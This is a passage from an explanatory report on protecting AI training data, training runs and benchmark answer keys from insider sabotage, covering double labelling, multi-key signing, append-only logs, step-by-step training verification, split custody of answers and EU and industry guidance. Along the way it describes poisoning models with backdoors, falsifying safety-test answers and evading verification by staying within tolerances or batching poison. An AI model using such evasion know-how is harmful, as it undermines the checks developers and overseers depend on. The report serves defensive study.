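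Having a second person label each item without seeing the first label can expose false labels. Suppose software gives each of 10,000 emails to two of 50 annotators, chosen at random, and a supervisor settles any disagreement. Each annotator labels 400 emails, and an honest partner will usually contradict a false label. Two colluding annotators would share only about eight emails (400 ÷ 49), too few for the spam attack. With ten colluders, about 370 emails would each go to two of them. If annotators could choose their own emails, two colluders would be enough, because they could pick the same ones.

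Double labelling roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it fails if a dishonest manager at the contracting firm tells all 50 annotators to give the same wrong labels. Getting the two labels for each item from different firms would make this attack harder.

Sample answers and code have no single correct version to check them against, so a second person has to read and approve them. Reviewing 10,000 sample answers at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. Even a careful reviewer could approve poisoned data that looks harmless, such as the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German.

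OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to the instructions, feedback data and reward functions that shape an AI agent's behaviour. Software should enforce this separation and choose the reviewer. xAI said that someone bypassed its review process in May 2025 to change Grok's instructions. An author and reviewer who collude can still get a bad change approved, and so can an executive with the power to waive the rule.

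### Misused keys and excessive access

A valid signature proves that someone used a key, but that person may have stolen it or borrowed a colleague's unlocked laptop. *Foundational Security Practices*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes a control that requires two or more administrators to cooperate to carry out a sensitive operation.

Suppose five release engineers have signing keys, and each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of turning dishonest or losing control of the key. If one key is enough to approve a release, the chance that an attacker can approve one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If a release needs two keys, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. This calculation assumes the five risks are independent, which is optimistic if one stolen administrator account gives access to several keys. Requiring two people also delays urgent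 repairs, and two colluding engineers can still approve any release.

A log kept outside the team can reveal misuse of a signing key, because the key's owner may notice a signature they did not make. NSA recommends a signed, append-only database that records each lasting edit as a new entry. NSA also tells developers to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to stop the run and audit the data if the check fails. Keeping every version takes storage, and NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete older material.

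An engineer and the person who keeps the log could collude to rewrite old entries. An outside auditor who holds earlier hashes of the log would detect this, but not a change that the pair never recorded.

Companies can also reduce the number of people with access. OWASP recommends keeping training data in separate areas, so that people such as application engineers can read it but not change it. It also suggests using protected hardware to hide the data from model engineers, even during training. Hiding the data is inconvenient and also weakens security in one way, because engineers who can't see the data can't notice poison in it.

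Access rules work only if the computer enforces them. Wang's employer, for example, had left his old password working. Even enforced rules do not stop someone whose job is to edit the file, and insiders who collude can combine their permissions.

### Tampering before the first record

If a vendor's employee poisons a dataset before delivery, the customer's first hash will be of the poisoned version, and every later check against it will show only that the data has not changed since. The NSA recommends inspecting and signing data on arrival and asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. The word "known" seriously limits that certificate, because an honest manager could sign it for a dataset that a colleague had secretly poisoned.

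Starting the records earlier leaves less time for unrecorded changes. A labelling program could record each annotator's answer as they enter it, so that later edits at the vendor's office would show up. The vendor would need new software and might have to reveal its sources and workers to customers. An annotator who colludes with the vendor's staff could still enter a false label from the start.

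Training software has the same weakness. A company can wipe its machines before each run and reinstall everything from an image, an approved copy of the operating system and libraries. If the allegations against Tian are true, this would have removed his altered copies of PyTorch each time. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry project, also recommends fixing the exact version of every library and checking its hash.

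Rebuilding takes time and prevents quick repairs on individual machines. It can also destroy evidence, so a company that suspects sabotage should copy the disks first. The person who builds the image and the person who approves it could collude to put tampered software into every run. Having two teams build the image separately and compare hashes would make this harder, though both teams could inherit a backdoor from the same compiler, as Thompson's colleagues did.

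The mix of training data needs a record too. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, 80 per cent of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. The person in charge of the run could triple the influence of poisoned forum posts, without editing any of them, by raising the forum share to 15 per cent. The coalition recommends recording these proportions cryptographically.

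### Repeating part of the training

An engineer can train on 250 documents and leave them out of the record. A verifier who repeats part of the training, as Choi and colleagues proposed, may catch this. If the verifier repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps and the documents were in 250 different batches, the chance of repeating at least one altered step is 92 per cent (1 − 0.99^250). If the engineer put them all in one batch, the chance is 1 per cent. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, so their pre-training results do not show whether a backdoor would work as well if the documents were all in one batch.

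Repeating a training step exposes tampering only if the verifier can tell tampering from rounding errors. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so an honest repeat usually produces slightly different weights. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

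One response is to allow for small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) checks blocks of fine-tuning inside protected hardware. Its check on a block's output passes if

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ ≤ τ

where *y* is the recorded output, *ŷ* is the repeated one and τ is the tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and also allows for honest differences between machines. A patient insider could try to keep each change within the tolerance.

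Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a tolerance in *OPEN-1B* by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order and use the same random numbers, which slowed training somewhat. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters this way and released its data, its code and a saved copy from every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one computer is impractical, so they ask many volunteers to check different steps. They argue that random checks are too weak to catch backdoors, which may need only a few examples, but their guarantee depends on volunteers eventually covering every step.

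*Proof-of-learning*, an earlier method, relied on a log that the trainer handed over for checking. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers later forged logs that passed this kind of check, using less computation than honest training. It is therefore safer to lock the record during training, before the trainer knows which steps the verifier will check.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) sign a compact fingerprint of the weights, calculated by multiplying them by a fixed matrix, after every training step. To leave the fingerprint unchanged, an attacker would have to alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the program repeats randomly chosen steps. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this added up to 19 per cent to training time, or nearly six days on a 30-day run, and 11 per cent to memory use.

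Liu and Sharma assume a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data and storage. But the fast version of their system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify a disguised program on the training machine. An insider who administers that machine may be able to attack the program. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this assumption, but they are too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite one method that takes up to a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion.

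The verifier should not report to the person who ran the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving the complete training record to a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes repeating randomly chosen parts of the training. Both reports are about governments that distrust each other, but a company could make the same arrangement with an outside auditor. The company would have to show the auditor its methods and data, and a dishonest auditor could tell the engineer which steps to leave untampered. Even an honest auditor would miss poison in the declared data, as Choi and colleagues' method does.

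### Who should hold a benchmark's answers?

One group should train the model and another should hold the answer key. In the earlier example, a model gained a 2.9-point lead because someone had tuned it to give 30 false answers. If nobody who can influence training can see the key, that attack requires collusion between the two groups. The drawback is that the training team sees only scores, so it learns less from the model's mistakes.

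This separation does not protect a safety test, because an evaluator can alter 21 answers and bring a dangerous model below the threshold without the training team's help. Changes to the answer key therefore also need a second person's approval.

A company can also give the questions, answers and scoring code to an outside custodian. Its own staff then can't edit the key, though the custodian's staff become insiders too. The questions still have to reach the model, and if the model runs on the company's servers, one of the company's engineers could record them. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose AI in the EU, forbids signatories to store or analyse outside evaluators' test runs without permission, but an employee could secretly break that rule. Running the model on the custodian's machines would prevent this, but would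 expose the model's weights to the custodian.

Custody also depends on the contract. Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath tests, but OpenAI had access to the solutions.

#### Splitting the key between two custodians

The owner can split the answer key between two custodians so that neither can read it alone. Suppose the answers A to D are numbered 0 to 3, and the right answer is C, or 2. The owner gives the first custodian a random number from 0 to 3, say 3. The second custodian gets the number from 0 to 3 that brings the total to 2, or to 2 plus a multiple of 4. Here that is also 3, because 3 + 3 = 6, which is 2 + 4. Either number alone is compatible with all four answers.

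Splitting the key stops one custodian from reading it but not from damaging it. If the second custodian changes their 3 to 0, the total becomes 3 and the answer changes from C to D, even though the custodian knew neither letter. The owner therefore also needs to publish a hash commitment to the complete key. Both custodians must take part in every scoring session. Together they can read the answers, and so can anyone who controls the computer that combines the two parts.

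#### Writing every question twice

Having two people independently write a question about the same fact can reveal false answers that were in the key from the start. A model that knows the fact should usually get both questions right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such pairs and, with untampered keys, gets only the first question right in 30 pairs and only the second right in another 30. If an insider falsifies 30 answers in the first key, the model will appear to get only the second question right in about 56 pairs, while the number with only the first right stays at about 30. That difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

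This doubles the work of writing the test, and some pairs will differ in difficulty even when nobody has tampered with them. Both authors would have to plant matching false answers to defeat the comparison.

### Does secrecy prevent outside scrutiny?

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes, as happened with FrontierMath. False answers planted by an insider could have gone unnoticed there for as long as the honest errors did.

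The usual reply is that a custodian can allow scrutiny without publishing everything at once. It can pay independent experts to check the questions under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the questions once they are retired. It can also release a random sample after each round of testing and replace those questions. A sample of 100 would very probably include at least one of the 30 false answers in the earlier example. The random releases are the stronger safeguard, because experts chosen by the custodian are less independent than the public.

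Better training records could also reduce the need to keep benchmark questions secret. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether a test question was in the training data, even when the developer does not publish that data. Benchmark owners could then publish more questions and reject models trained on them. But these checks detect only exact matches, and Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrased questions also raises scores.

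### What is recommended and what is required?

Official and industry guidance recommends many of these controls, but EU law requires much less. The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Legal force | Measures most relevant to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2025 | Advice | Signed revisions, an append-only database, a check before each run |
| Coalition for Secure AI, 2025 | Advice | Signed copies of the model during training, recorded data mixtures, tamper-evident logs |
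| OWASP | Advice | Staff screening, separate data areas, separate authors, reviewers and deployers |
| AI Office's Code, 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance | Background checks, checks of training data for tampering, integrity tests of staff |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Management of data origin and labelling, few errors in datasets |

NSA's advice is strongest on detecting changes to data after it arrives. None of its ten general practices requires a second person to approve a change. NSA also suggests that abrupt changes in a model's inputs or performance are more likely to be an attack, while gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift in the data. That rule of thumb works better against an outsider with one chance than against an employee who can make small changes for months.

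The EU's AI Act is binding, but it treats the problem as one of data quality. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, developers of high-risk systems must manage the origin, collection and labelling of their data, and keep training and test sets as free of errors as possible. False labels are errors whoever made them, so a developer that never checked its labels could be in breach. But the article does not mention tampering, signatures or insiders, or specify who may change the data.

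Security is covered by a different article, the European Commission's *Article 15*. Its original wording requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which would not normally describe an employee with permission to edit the data. The same paragraph requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", without limiting them to outsiders. A regulator could therefore argue that the duty covers insiders, though the text is unclear on this.

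Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their designs later change significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

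The standards may be more specific than the law. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport outlines a June 2025 draft standard with a clause on poisoned data. He leads the European working group responsible for it.

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and that developers may follow the AI Office's Code or show compliance in another way. The Code's security commitments cover only models that could pose risks across society. They are also the most direct on insiders, with a section that names sabotage of training and lists one measure against it, checking the training data for signs of tampering, which would not reveal poisoned training code.

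The Code has two other gaps. It requires background checks for people who could get access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them, but this may leave out annotators and data vendors. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already public. The exempt model can still contain a backdoor, even though a thief would have little reason to steal it when the better one is free to download.

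### Company policies and evidence from known cases

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy in its original 2024 study committed the developer to securing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. Preventing theft does not prevent sabotage, because an engineer can poison a dataset without stealing anything. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on Substack, rates the leading companies' security at roughly the third level of a scale from the research institute RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not attackers with greater resources. The rating is broad and the scale is mainly about theft of weights, but the rating is consistent with the companies' admission that they can't yet stop insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

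The public cases more often show controls failing than succeeding. At ByteDance, login records narrowed the search to two people, but only after months of failed training. The closest to a direct test of reviewers is Roesner and Kohno's experiment, in which an AI security reviewer did not stop the unsafe rule until the second round. Successes at real companies are harder to count, because a company has little reason to announce that a reviewer rejected a bad change, and the reviewer may never learn whether it was sabotage or a mistake.
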